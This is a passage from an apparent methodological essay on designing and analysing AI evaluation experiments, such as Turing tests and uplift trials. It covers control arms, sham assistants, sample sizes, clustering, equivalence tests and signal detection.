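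Newer AI judges have also struggled with speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine models classified spoken dialogues with an average accuracy of 45%. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 63%, and people scored 73%. Several models labelled most dialogues as human, while another was biased towards labelling them as machine. An arm with an obviously poor machine would expose the bias towards "human", and an arm with real people would expose the bias towards "machine". *Inverse Turing Bench* includes text conversations with ELIZA, so researchers can use it to run the same check on current models.

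### A ladder of controls

Jones and Bergen concede that a critic could always demand a harder baseline than ELIZA. The critic could make the same objection to any single chatbot that replaced it. A stronger design uses several controls of increasing quality. Drug researchers do something similar when they randomly assign patients to different doses, including zero, to see whether the effect grows with the dose.

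The three-party experiments came close to testing a graded series of systems. Their six machine witnesses had win rates from 22% to 73%, so interrogators were evidently responding to differences over a wide range. But the researchers had not chosen the witnesses to form such a series, and they could not have known beforehand where each would fall. GPT-4o, for example, won about as often as ELIZA.

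Researchers could create a graded set of controls by giving one model several prompts. On the 2023 website, GPT-4's pass rate ranged from 6% with the worst prompt to 50% with the best. A team could pick prompts that passed about 20%, 30% and 40% of the time in a pilot study, preregister the order it expects, and test them on new interrogators alongside the chatbot being studied. Interrogators could then identify the controls by roughly the same signs as that chatbot, which isn't true of ELIZA. The pilot would have to be large enough that the prompts' ranking wasn't mostly due to chance.

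Suppose the chatbot's true pass rate is 50% and every arm has 100 games. The experiment will distinguish the chatbot from the 30% control about 83% of the time, but from the 40% control only about 30% of the time. If it distinguishes the chatbot from the 30% control but not from the 40% one, readers learn roughly how small a difference it can detect. A critic who wants a harder baseline can then specify how much harder it should be, and the team can calculate how many more games they would need. Each additional control needs its own participants, which is probably why most researchers use only one weak control.

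A control can also be weak in only one respect. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, limited an AI to a debater's message length and speed. A generally poor chatbot in its place would have shown only that participants could tell good persuasion from bad, not what made the unrestricted AI persuasive.

### Weak and strong controls in uplift trials

In an uplift trial, the weak system can be an older AI model. People in both arms have a chat window, spend time typing questions and expect some help, and the researchers don't have to tell them which model they have. Any difference in performance comes from the newer model. The trial needs a third arm without AI to also measure what AI adds overall. Published trials with all three arms are hard to find.

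But when an uplift trial finds no benefit, researchers can't use a weak control to find out why. The AI may be useless for the task, or the trial may have been unable to detect any help, perhaps because the task was too hard or the participants gave up. To tell which, researchers need a control that surely helps, such as an experienced scientist whom participants can ask for advice. This control serves the same purpose as the standard drug in a three-arm trial. If participants with an expert do no better than those without one, a null result for the AI is only weak evidence that the AI is useless.

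Sometimes the main comparison provides this evidence without an extra arm. The medical trial by Bean and colleagues found that chatbot users were worse at naming conditions, so it could evidently detect differences on that measure. It found no difference in the choice of care, and the result for naming conditions doesn't guarantee that it could have detected one, even though the researchers measured both outcomes in the same people.

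### Sham assistants and the effect of expectation

People who know they have an AI may try harder or feel more confident, which alone may improve their results. Random assignment doesn't remove this effect, because only one arm has the AI. To measure it, researchers can use a *sham assistant*, a system that participants believe to be an AI but that does nothing.

*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) reports two such experiments, with 369 and 100 people. Participants solved word puzzles and believed that an AI was adapting the puzzles to them in some rounds, although the difficulty never changed. The belief raised their expectations. People with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, but this is only a correlation, and good puzzle solvers may expect to do well.

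A later experiment did find a difference in performance. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, flashed a letter on a screen for a twentieth of a second and asked people which of two letters it was. They attached electrodes to participants' fingers and told them that in half of the 400 trials, an AI would use their stress levels to adjust the pace. No AI was involved. With the sham AI "on", people took an average of 604 milliseconds to answer and got 90.1% right, compared with 611 milliseconds and 89.4% when it was "off".

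The researchers told about half of the 64 participants that the AI would make them perform worse and feel more stressed. This warning made no detectable difference. Most participants still expected to do better with the AI, and the improvement was similar in both groups.

The sham's effect on performance is very small. Practice alone made people 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment, about three times as large an effect. It's also unclear whether belief was responsible. When the researchers revealed the deception, only 27 of the 64 participants said they had fully believed in the AI, and those who hadn't believed in it showed the same improvement. If expectation causes the effect, it should be weaker in people who expected nothing, though some may have claimed in hindsight to have been suspicious.

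Expectation had a much larger effect on how people judged their own performance. Averaged over estimates from before and after the task, participants put their score at 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it, a difference of 6 percentage points, when the real difference was 0.7. A survey that asks workers whether an AI tool makes them more productive could therefore find a benefit where none exists. Zhang and colleagues, however, used a test with right and wrong answers and found an uplift of 31 points for novices on one set of biology questions, which is far too large for an effect of this size to explain.

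Kloft and colleagues distinguish such *placebo studies*, which compare a sham with nothing, from *placebo-controlled studies*, which compare a real treatment with a sham. An uplift trial could make both comparisons. If 30% of people succeed at a task alone, 33% with a sham assistant and 50% with a real one, then 3 of the 20 percentage points gained come from expectation and 17 from what the assistant provides.

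A sham chatbot is much harder to arrange than a sham that supposedly adjusts the pace of a task. Users would notice within minutes that its answers were useless and would stop expecting it to help. They would also waste time on it. Suppose 30% of users succeed with no assistant, 25% with the sham and 50% with the real assistant. Comparing the real assistant with the sham gives an uplift of 25 points, although having the assistant raises success by only 20. The FDA describes the same problem with skin creams, where the base that carries the drug can itself do harm, and notes that comparison with an untreated arm shows the combined effect of drug and base. An older model is a more convincing stand-in than a useless chatbot, but its answers may be good enough to help.

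Whether researchers should subtract the effect of expectation depends on what they want to know. Someone who uses a chatbot at home also expects it to help, and any extra effort that results is part of the effect of access to AI. The comparison with no assistant is therefore the right one for forecasting what people will manage with AI. The comparison with a sham is better for finding out whether the assistant's answers themselves helped.

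## How many participants and conversations are needed?

Every arm of an experiment needs its own participants, including an arm with a weak chatbot or a sham assistant. Researchers have to choose the smallest difference they want to detect and recruit enough people to detect it. They usually aim for 80% power, which is a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference if it exists. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) describes 80% as a compromise between certainty and cost.

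### Testing one rate against 50%

Suppose a company tests its chatbot in *n* conversations, each with a different interrogator, and the true pass rate is *p*. The observed rate will vary by chance around *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

If the true rate were 50%, that standard deviation would be 0.5 / √*n*. A two-sided test at the 5% level calls a result significant when it lies more than 1.96 of these standard deviations from 50%. To cross that line four times out of five, the true rate has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond it, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its center. This gives

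*p* − 0.5 = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / √*n*

and therefore

*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

For a true rate of 64%, the square root is 0.48, and *n* = [(0.98 + 0.40) / 0.14]², or about 98. The table gives the number of conversations for other rates, rounded up. The last column uses 2.81 instead of 1.96 in the formula.

| True rate | Gap from 50% | Conversations at the 0.05 level | Conversations at the 0.005 level |
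|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 points | 47 | 81 |
| 64% | 14 points | 98 | 167 |
| 60% | 10 points | 194 | 330 |
| 55% | 5 points | 783 | 1,329 |
| 52% | 2 points | 4,904 | 8,318 |

The numbers also apply to rates below 50% (45% needs as many conversations as 55%) and to win rates in a three-party test. At the 0.05 level, the number of conversations needed is roughly 2 divided by the square of the gap between the rate and 50%, so halving the gap quadruples the number.

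*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Of 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, six were within 10 points of an even split. The median distance from an even split among those six was 7.2 points, and detecting a difference of that size with 90% power takes about 506 votes. Lee concludes that an inconclusive comparison often means too few votes rather than equally good models.

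Lee suggests calculating the sample size from the gap observed in a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments. In one of Lee's examples, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot comparisons, which implies that about 731 judgments are needed. But the 95% confidence interval for 28 wins out of 50 runs from about 42% to 69%. If the true rate is 69%, 73 judgments would be enough, and if it is 50%, there is no gap to detect. A pilot of this size can reveal a very large gap, but it's a poor basis for an exact sample size. Planning for the smallest gap that would matter is safer.

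### Comparing two arms

When researchers compare two arms, both rates are uncertain. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number needed in each arm is

*n* per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a true difference between 50% and 60% takes about 385 conversations per arm, or 770 in total. Testing a rate of 60% against a fixed 50% takes 194 conversations.

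In the 2024 Turing test by Jones and Bergen, people passed 67% of the time and GPT-4 54%. If those are the true rates, the formula gives

7.84 × (0.221 + 0.248) / 0.13² ≈ 218 per arm

With about 100 per arm, the experiment had a 47% chance of detecting the difference between people (67%) and GPT-4 (54%). Jones and Bergen reported that the difference was significant (p = 0.017). However, a simple comparison of those rates with 100 per arm gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the evidence that people outperformed GPT-4 is weaker than reported.

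The same experiment had far more games than it needed to distinguish GPT-4 from ELIZA, since their pass rates of 54% and 22% require only about 33 games per arm. Moving 60 of ELIZA's 100 interrogators to GPT-4 and the human witnesses would have raised the chance of detecting the difference between those two from 47% to about 58%. The change would have helped little in comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, which passed 50% of the time. Detecting a true difference of 4 points takes about 2,450 games per arm, so the experiment had almost no chance of doing so.

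### The price of a stricter threshold

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims about AI. If researchers test 100 such claims with 80% power and 10 of the claims are true, then at the 0.05 level they will get significant results for about 8 of the true claims and 4 or 5 of the 90 false ones. More than a third of their significant results will therefore be false positives. At the 0.005 level with the same power, about 5% will be. The stricter threshold helps less when the claims are more plausible before testing. If half of them were true, about 6% of the significant results would be false positives at the 0.05 level.

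Keeping the same power at the stricter significance level takes about 70% more participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* allows a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group. For other studies, it advises planning for a *Cohen's d* (the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups) of 0.3 to 0.4, unless earlier studies suggest another figure.

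According to Brysbaert and Stevens, detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations with 80% power takes 99 people per group at the 0.05 level, and an effect of 0.3 takes 175. At the 0.005 level, the numbers rise to about 170 and 300 per group, or 340 and 600 in total. The studies discussed in Paskov and colleagues' interviews with researchers had a median of 110 participants. A trial that splits 110 people into two equal groups has 80% power only for effects of at least 0.53 at the 0.05 level, or 0.70 at the 0.005 level. Few uplift trials so far could have met the 0.005 standard unless the AI had a very large effect.

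Finding out who benefits most requires even more participants. To test whether AI helps experts more than novices, researchers have to estimate the uplift in each group from half the participants, which doubles the variance of each estimate. Subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. The comparison therefore needs four times as many participants as measuring the overall uplift if the difference between experts and novices is as large as that uplift, and sixteen times as many if the difference is half as large.

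### Judgments are not participants

These formulas assume that conversations are independent, which is reasonable if each interrogator holds only one. If 100 interrogators hold eight conversations each, their 800 verdicts contain less information than one verdict each from 800 people would, because a suspicious interrogator will tend to reject all eight witnesses.

The *intraclass correlation coefficient*, or ICC, measures how alike one person's judgments are. It is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between people. At 0, two verdicts from the same person are no more alike than verdicts from two strangers. At 1, each person gives the same verdict every time. Dreyhaupt, Mayer and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, explain the idea with students in seminar groups, whose exam grades are alike partly because they share a teacher.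 The number of observations has to grow by a factor called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

Here *m* is the number of judgments per person. With eight judgments each and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, so the 800 verdicts are equivalent to about 800 / 1.7 = 471 independent ones. With an ICC of 0.3, they are equivalent to 258. A company that needs 783 independent conversations to detect a pass rate of 55% would have to hold about 1,330 conversations with 167 interrogators if the ICC is 0.1.

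Each additional judgment from the same person adds less information. With an ICC of 0.1, judgments from 100 people are worth fewer than 100 / 0.1 = 1,000 independent judgments, however many each person gives. In an extreme case that Lee describes, detecting a true rate of 55% with 90% power takes 1,051 independent judgments, but no number of judgments would be enough if they all came from a single cluster with an ICC of just 0.001.

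Researchers rarely know the ICC in advance, but they can estimate it from a pilot or earlier studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers publish the value they find so that others can use it in planning, as do Dreyhaupt and colleagues.

In Jones and Bergen's three-party experiments, each interrogator played four rounds but met a given persona-prompted model only once. GPT-4.5's 147 games with Prolific workers therefore came from 147 different interrogators, so repeated judgments by the same person did not reduce the precision of its win rate. Clustering matters more for pooled figures, such as interrogators' accuracy across all 1,023 games. At most 284 people played those games as interrogators, so with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the games would give about as much precision as 810 independent ones. Human witnesses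 also took part in several rounds, so an unconvincing witness could have lost to the same model more than once.

### A study with 72,191 tests

*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026) reports one of the largest experiments of this kind. The researchers collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, including conversation, image captioning and color estimation. In 72,191 tests, 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges tried to tell which responses came from AI. Human judges labelled AI captions as AI 46% of the time and AI conversation excerpts 47% of the time.

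If the human judges had carried out all the tests, each would have done about 38. With an ICC of 0.1, the design effect would be 4.7, leaving the equivalent of about 15,500 independent tests. That is still enough to detect a difference from 50% of just over one percentage point. With so much data, even trivial differences become statistically significant, so the size of a difference matters more than its significance.

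The relevant sample size also depends on the claim. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues found almost no correlation between a system's ability to imitate people and its scores on conventional measures of AI performance. That comparison included at most 37 AI systems, and even 37 give 80% power only to detect correlations of about 0.45 or stronger. Additional judges would have made the measurement of each system more precise but would not have increased the number of systems.

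A large sample does not make an unfair comparison fair. The AI judges outperformed the human judges, but in most of the tests the researchers had trained the AI judges on labelled examples, while the human judges had no training. In a separate experiment, people received feedback on examples. When the researchers gave an AI judge only as many examples as these people saw, people did better at color estimation, but the AI judge still did better on two other vision tasks.

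### Prompts and tasks are samples too

Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about more than the exact materials they used. If 1,000 people talk to a chatbot that follows a single prompt, researchers get a precise pass rate for that prompt but learn much less about how the model would do with another. GPT-4's pass rates on Jones and Bergen's public website, for example, varied widely across prompts.

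Suppose that a model's true pass rate varies between reasonable prompts with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average over *k* prompts and *N* conversations will then have a standard error of about

√(0.10² / *k* + 0.24 / *N*)

The standard error is 10.1 points with one prompt and 1,000 conversations, and nearly all of it comes from the choice of prompt. Dividing the 1,000 conversations equally among ten prompts reduces it to 3.5 points without adding participants.

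The number of prompts needed depends on the claim. One successful prompt is enough to show that a model *can* pass for human. The best prompt is also the most relevant one for deception, since someone who wants to deceive people will look for it rather than use an average one. Showing that one model is generally more humanlike than another requires several prompts for each.

The tasks in an uplift trial are a sample, just as the participants are. The medical trial by Bean and colleagues had 1,298 participants but only ten scenarios, so its conclusions about those scenarios are much firmer than any conclusion about medical problems in general. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* describes the mistake of generalizing from too few stimuli in brain imaging. Many researchers are content to compare two sets of five pictures, although most would distrust a comparison of two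 groups of five people.

Differences between test materials can add to the uncertainty of a result. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people completed 233 sessions of 20 images each, or 4,660 judgments, with an average accuracy of 54%. The margin of error is 1.4 points if every judgment is treated as independent. But the images came from a set of only 120, and some were consistently more deceptive than others. If accuracy varied between images with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error for images of this kind would be about 3 points, even before accounting for the fact that the same people judged many images.

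### Modelling people and items together

Statisticians deal with both kinds of variation in a single *mixed-effects model*. For a Turing test with several prompts, it might be

log-odds of a "human" verdict = baseline + effect of the arm + interrogator's leniency + prompt's success

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and modeling on this scale keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. The model treats the interrogators and prompts as random draws from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. Interrogator and prompt effects are *crossed* if each interrogator can be paired with many prompts and each prompt with many interrogators. A fuller model also lets the effect of the arm vary across interrogators and prompts, since a new chatbot may fool some people more than others.

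If *P* people each judge the same *I* items, the variance of the overall average is

*V*(people) / *P* + *V*(items) / *I* + *V*(rest) / (*P* × *I*)

Adding people shrinks the first and last terms but not the middle one. This is why Brysbaert and Stevens warn that an experiment with too few items can't reach adequate statistical power, however many participants it recruits.

In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), 47 people each rated the answers of 10 models to 62 questions, giving 29,140 ratings in total and 2,914 for each model. Suppose that differences between people make up 20% of the variance and differences between questions 10%. The formula then gives

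0.20 / 47 + 0.10 / 62 + 0.70 / 2,914 = 0.0061

A model's average rating would be as precise as the average of about 164 (1 / 0.0061) independent ratings. Comparisons between models are more precise because the same people rated all ten models on the same questions. A generous rater or an easy question raises every model's score, so these effects largely cancel out when models are compared.

Clustering by item can reduce the effective sample size just as much when the judges are language models. *AMEL* (2026), which examines whether earlier messages bias these models' judgments, has 8,387 bias scores from 63 items. Because scores on the same item are similar, *AMEL* estimates that they are equivalent to about 870 independent observations.

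Brysbaert and Stevens examined this with data from 1,020 people who had responded to 420 words. These people recognized a word about 16 milliseconds faster after briefly seeing a string of letters that closely resembled it than after seeing a less similar one. Simulated experiments with 40 of the people and 40 of the words detected this effect only 41% of the time. The standardized effect rose from 0.19 when the researchers averaged over 20 words to 0.87 when they averaged over all 420, although the underlying effect was the same. An effect size from an earlier paper is therefore a poor guide to sample size unless the new experiment has a similar number of items per person.

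### Why small studies exaggerate

An underpowered study will probably miss a real effect. If it finds one, the estimate is likely to be too large, because only an unusually large result can reach significance in a small sample.

Suppose a chatbot's true pass rate is 55% and many teams each test it in 50 conversations. A team needs at least 33 "human" verdicts (66%) for its pass rate to be significantly above 50%. About 8% of the teams will reach that threshold, and their average pass rate will be 68%. If only these teams publish, readers will see an average lead of 18 points over chance when the true lead is 5. If each team held 783 conversations instead, about 80% would find a significant lead, and the average pass rate among those teams would be 55.6%.

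Researchers call this the *winner's curse*, and it can also make the next experiment too small. A team that plans for 80% power based on the published 68% will conclude that it needs only 59 conversations. With that many, it has roughly a one-in-ten chance of detecting the true rate of 55%. The team may then report that the earlier finding did not replicate, even though the chatbot does pass more than half the time.

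A stricter significance threshold makes the exaggeration worse unless the sample also grows. At the 0.005 level, a team with 50 conversations needs at least 36 "human" verdicts (72%) to report a pass rate significantly above chance.

Published research shows a similar pattern. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a 2026 project by Tyner and colleagues, in which replications of social and behavioral studies typically found effects less than half as large as the originals. Small samples are probably only part of the reason, since selective analysis also inflates effects. Publishing every result regardless of its p-value would remove the bias from the average estimate, but each small study would still be imprecise.

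### When recruits are few

Researchers can't always find more participants. Experts are expensive, and one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recruited law students because practicing lawyers cost too much. Several methods let researchers learn more from the participants they have.

One way to reduce the number of participants needed is to measure each person under both conditions. Brysbaert and Stevens calculate that detecting an effect of 0.4 takes 51 people if everyone does the task both ways, compared with 198 split between two groups, partly because differences in ability cancel out. The size of the reduction depends on how consistently people perform across the two conditions. Researchers also need different but equally difficult tasks for each condition, and they need to randomize the order because people improve with practice. The design works badly when people learn something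 from using the AI that affects how they later perform without it.

Several tasks per condition also help, up to a limit set by the ICC. With 20 experts and an ICC of 0.3, four tasks each give as much information as 42 independent results, and eight tasks each give as much as 52, but adding more tasks can never raise this above 67. *How Many Participants?* reports simulated experiments based on reaction times from more than 400 people. For a fixed total number of trials, power was generally highest when the trials were spread over many participants. Adding tasks per person is therefore a good choice when people are scarce, but recruiting more people is better if the money would cover it.

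A graded score can detect smaller effects than a pass/fail result with the same number of participants, because pass/fail treats someone who almost finished a task like someone who never started. If scores follow a bell curve and half the participants pass, a trial that records only pass or fail needs about 1.6 times as many people to detect a small effect. If only one in ten passes, it needs almost three times as many. Low success rates can also make plans based on pass/fail outcomes unreliable. In the 2025 laboratory trial of AI help for novices in biology, fewer people succeeded than the researchers had assumed. Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommended scoring the separate steps of a complex task. Researchers should choose and register the scoring beforehand, and the steps they score should matter to the final result, since an AI might help people with the easy early steps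 but not with the one that decides the outcome.

A *sequential design* lets researchers stop early without the false positives that come from repeated checking. They fix the number of checks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each. Under Stuart Pocock's standard rule, a team that checks its data halfway and at the end uses a significance threshold of about 0.029 both times, which keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. To detect a pass rate of 60% with 80% power, the team must be prepared to hold 216 conversations, compared with 194 if it checked only at the end. But if the true rate is 60%, it can stop after 108 conversations nearly half the time and will need about 166 on average. Experiments that stop early tend to overestimate the effect. In this example, the team can stop halfway only if the observed rate is at least 61%, which is above the true rate. The design also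 saves little in a laboratory trial where everyone takes part during the same weeks.

Finally, researchers can report the smallest effect that their experiment had an 80% chance of detecting, so that readers don't mistake a null result for evidence that the arms are equal. For a single pass rate based on 50 conversations, the smallest detectable difference from 50% is about 19 points. For two arms of 100 with rates near 50%, the smallest detectable difference between them is about 20 points. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), an experiment on whether talking to a chatbot shifts people's values, has 50 participants in each of four conditions and reports the smallest detectable effect beside every null result.

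The power calculation should use the sample size and the threshold, not the observed effect. *Response drift across frontier large language models* reports more than 99% power to detect the difference it found between two tiers of models, but power calculated this way adds no information beyond the p-value. After data collection, a confidence interval is more informative. Establishing that a difference is too small to matter usually takes even more participants.

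## How should a result near chance be read?

Four different situations can produce a 50% win rate in a Turing test, so the result alone is not clear evidence that the machine succeeded. The machine may be indistinguishable from a person. The interrogators may have guessed. The experiment may have had too few games to reveal a difference. Opposite effects may also have cancelled out, with some interrogators easily catching the machine and others regularly preferring it to the real person.

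| Explanation | What the data would also show | Design feature that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| The interrogators guessed | Even a poor chatbot scores near 50% | An arm with a weak system such as ELIZA |
| There were too few games | A wide confidence interval | A sample large enough for an equivalence test |
| Opposite effects cancelled | Rates far from 50% in some groups or individuals | Groups fixed in advance, or several judgments per interrogator |
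| The machine is indistinguishable | A narrow interval around 50% in every group, while interrogators still catch the poor chatbot | All of the above together |

ELIZA's low scores showed that most interrogators in Jones and Bergen's experiments weren't guessing, and confidence ratings provide another check. In the 2024 experiment, interrogators who felt surer of their verdict on ELIZA were more often right. The link was weaker for the GPT models, and for human witnesses, surer interrogators were more often wrong. Interrogators seem to have had definite ideas about what a machine sounds like that helped them identify ELIZA but not people.

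### How a small sample can help a machine pass

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if the rate at which interrogators judge it human is not significantly below 50%, provided that ELIZA's rate is. They acknowledge Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford's 1995 objection that this amounts to confirming a null hypothesis. The ELIZA condition partly addresses the objection, but the criterion is still easier to meet with fewer games.

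GPT-4.5 without a persona won 32 of its 76 games with Prolific workers, or 42%. That is not significantly below 50% (one-sided p = 0.09), so it met the criterion in this group. GPT-4.5 with the persona played 147 games with the same population. If the version without a persona had also won 42% of 147 games, the p-value would have been about 0.03 and it would have failed. Jones and Bergen don't claim that the version without a persona passes robustly, because it did much worse with undergraduates.

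### Testing for equivalence

In an *equivalence test*, researchers have to show that a difference is small. They choose a margin, assume that the true difference is larger, and claim equivalence only if the data contradict that assumption. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing whether people notice manipulated images, uses this test. Its null hypothesis is that people's average ratings of real and altered images differ by more than the margin.

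The usual method consists of two one-sided tests. GPT-4 passed 54 times in 100 games in 2024, and the standard error of that rate is √(0.54 × 0.46 / 100) = 0.0498. With a margin of 10 percentage points, the true rate has to lie between 40% and 60%. The tests compare 54% with each limit:

(0.54 − 0.40) / 0.0498 = 2.81, p = 0.002

(0.60 − 0.54) / 0.0498 = 1.20, p = 0.11

Both p-values must be below 0.05, and the second is not. A 90% confidence interval gives the same result, because it leaves 5% at each end, matching the two tests. It runs from about 46% to 62%, past the 60% limit. GPT-4's pass rate is therefore neither significantly different from 50% nor demonstrably within 10 points of it.

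An experiment with 100 games could hardly have shown equivalence. Only 49, 50 or 51 passes would have been enough, and a machine with a true rate of exactly 50% lands there about 24% of the time. For 80% power when the true rate is 50%, the number of games needed with a margin of *δ* is

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / *δ*²

The 1.282 gives each of the two tests 90% power, since the result can fall outside the margin on either side. In the most favorable case, the formula gives about 214 games for a margin of 10 points and 857 for a margin of 5. If GPT-4's true rate is 54%, showing that it lies within 10 points of 50% takes about 427 games, and showing that it lies within 5 takes more than 15,000.

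Choosing a margin means judging how large a difference from chance matters. A margin of 10 points is generous, because a machine could count as equivalent to chance even if interrogators identified it nearly 60% of the time. *Response drift across frontier large language models* uses a margin of 5 points for its comparisons of models and also reports results for 3 and 7 points, so readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

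*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which measures what language models can report about their own computation, instead reports the tightest margin the data support. For GPT-4 that margin is 4 + 1.645 × 4.98, or about 12 points. Readers can then decide whether 12 points is small. The same work has more than 11,000 paired trials, enough for an ordinary test against chance to detect trivial effects. A machine's pass rate of 52% over 10,000 games would differ significantly from 50% but still be well within 5 points of it.

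### Bayes factors

A *Bayes factor* compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. If GPT-4's true rate is exactly 50%, the probability of 54 passes in 100 games is 5.8%. The alternative hypothesis needs a probability for each possible rate. If every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so is every count from 0 to 100 passes, and the probability of 54 is 1/101, or 0.99%. The Bayes factor is 5.8 / 0.99 = 5.9 in favor of a 50% rate. Someone who initially gave the two hypotheses equal chances should now be about 85% confident that the true rate is 50%.

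But hardly anyone expected a pass rate of 5% or 95%, and including such rates in the alternative lowers the probability it gives to 54 passes. If the alternative covers only rates from 40% to 60%, that probability rises to 4.4% and the Bayes factor falls to 1.3, which is almost no evidence. Because the Bayes factor depends on the alternative as well as the data, researchers who plan to use one should also register the alternative.

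Unlike an ordinary p-value, a Bayes factor can support the null hypothesis. Here, though, the null hypothesis is a rate of exactly 50%, which is of doubtful interest because no real machine is likely to match chance exactly. A Bayesian interval avoids this problem. Jones and Bergen calculated one from 44% to 63% for GPT-4, which contains the true rate with 95% probability if their starting assumptions are right. If all rates are equally likely beforehand, GPT-4's rate has about an 89% probability of lying between 40% and 60%. This agrees with the equivalence test, where a p-value of 0.11 fell short of the usual standard.

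### Good enough, or the same?

A *non-inferiority test* uses only one side of the margin. It tests whether a new treatment is no worse than the standard one by more than a chosen amount, and allows for it to be better. Saab, Stutz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, made such a claim for AMIE, Google's medical dialogue system. In a randomized, blinded study, AMIE and 21 primary care physicians worked through 100 simulated multi-visit cases. Specialists assessed the management plans, and AMIE's reasoning was non-inferior to the physicians'. AMIE also scored better on how precise its treatments and tests were.

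A one-sided test suits this purpose because nobody would reject a medical system for being better than doctors. However, a system can be "non-inferior" and still be slightly worse than doctors. With a margin of 10 points, a system that is truly 3 points worse can pass if the study is large enough.

GPT-4 would not have met this standard in 2024. Human witnesses passed 13 percentage points more often, and the one-sided 95% upper limit on that gap was 25 points. If GPT-4 had truly passed as often as people did, at 67%, the experiment would have needed about 273 games in each arm to show that it was no more than 10 points worse.

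### Why 50% is not the natural null in a two-party test

The comparison with people matters because interrogators who see no difference between people and machines will accept both as human equally often, but not necessarily half the time. They might accept 70% of both if they tend to trust strangers, or 30% if they have just read about chatbot scams.

Some discussions instead use a target of 30%, from Turing's 1950 prediction. Jones and Bergen reasonably call that number arbitrary. In their 2024 experiment, ELIZA's confidence interval reached 31%, so they could not rule out that a program from 1966 meets the target.

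*Signal detection theory* separates interrogators' ability to tell two things apart from their preference for one answer. It treats each witness as making a more or less human impression on the interrogator, who answers "human" if the impression is strong enough. The ability is called *sensitivity* and written *d*′ ("d-prime"):

*d*′ = z(human pass rate) − z(machine pass rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. A *d*′ of 0 means that interrogators accept people and machines equally often. The table shows how much interrogators' ability to tell people from machines can vary when the machine's pass rate is 50%. The last column is the accuracy the theory predicts for an interrogator who sees both witnesses and has to pick the person.

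| People pass | Machine passes | *d*′ | Accuracy with both witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | −0.25 | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 67% | 50% | 0.44 | 62% |
| 90% | 50% | 1.28 | 82% |

For GPT-4 in 2024, *d*′ is z(0.67) − z(0.54) = 0.44 − 0.10 = 0.34. An interrogator with that sensitivity and no preference for either answer would be right about 57% of the time when judging one witness and 60% when choosing between two. With about 100 games per arm, the 95% interval for *d*′ runs from roughly 0, which means no ability to tell the model from a person, to 0.7, which means picking the person out of two witnesses 69% of the time. For ELIZA, *d*′ was 1.2.

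The interval just reaches zero, so the evidence that GPT-4 did worse than people is borderline. Jones and Bergen's preprint reports a z of 2.42 for this difference, but the counts that fit its rounded percentages, 68 of 101 for people and 54 of 100 for GPT-4, give z = 1.93 and p = 0.054 in the same kind of regression. Comparing people with GPT-3.5, which had 51 of 101, does give 2.42. Likewise, the preprint's z of 4.11 for GPT-4 against ELIZA matches the result for GPT-3.5 against ELIZA. Jones and Bergen may have taken both figures from a regression that used GPT-3.5 as the reference group, though only the individual verdicts could confirm this.

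Jones and Bergen still place GPT-4 below people in the abstract of their 2025 conference version, and they are probably right. The best estimate of the gap is 13 points, and people had also outscored GPT-4 on the earlier website.

Researchers can also run an equivalence test on *d*′. In *BEAGLE*, Wang, Cohn and colleagues (2026) built a system that imitates students learning to program, including their mistakes and long bouts of debugging. Seventy-one people judged whether records came from real students, and 52.8% of their 852 judgments were correct. They favoured one answer, giving it for 62.2% of the records where it was correct and 56.6% of those where it was wrong. These rates give a *d*′ of 0.15. Wang and colleagues used a margin of 0.3 on either side of zero and found equivalence (p = 0.038).

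This is a better argument than a nonsignificant difference, but it succeeds only narrowly. The p-value matches a calculation that treats all 852 judgments as independent, although each person made 12 of them. If similarity among each person's judgments raised the standard error by about 8%, the p-value would exceed 0.05. The sample of records is another concern, because many of the records from real students came from a pilot study with only 13 sessions.

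### When opposite effects cancel

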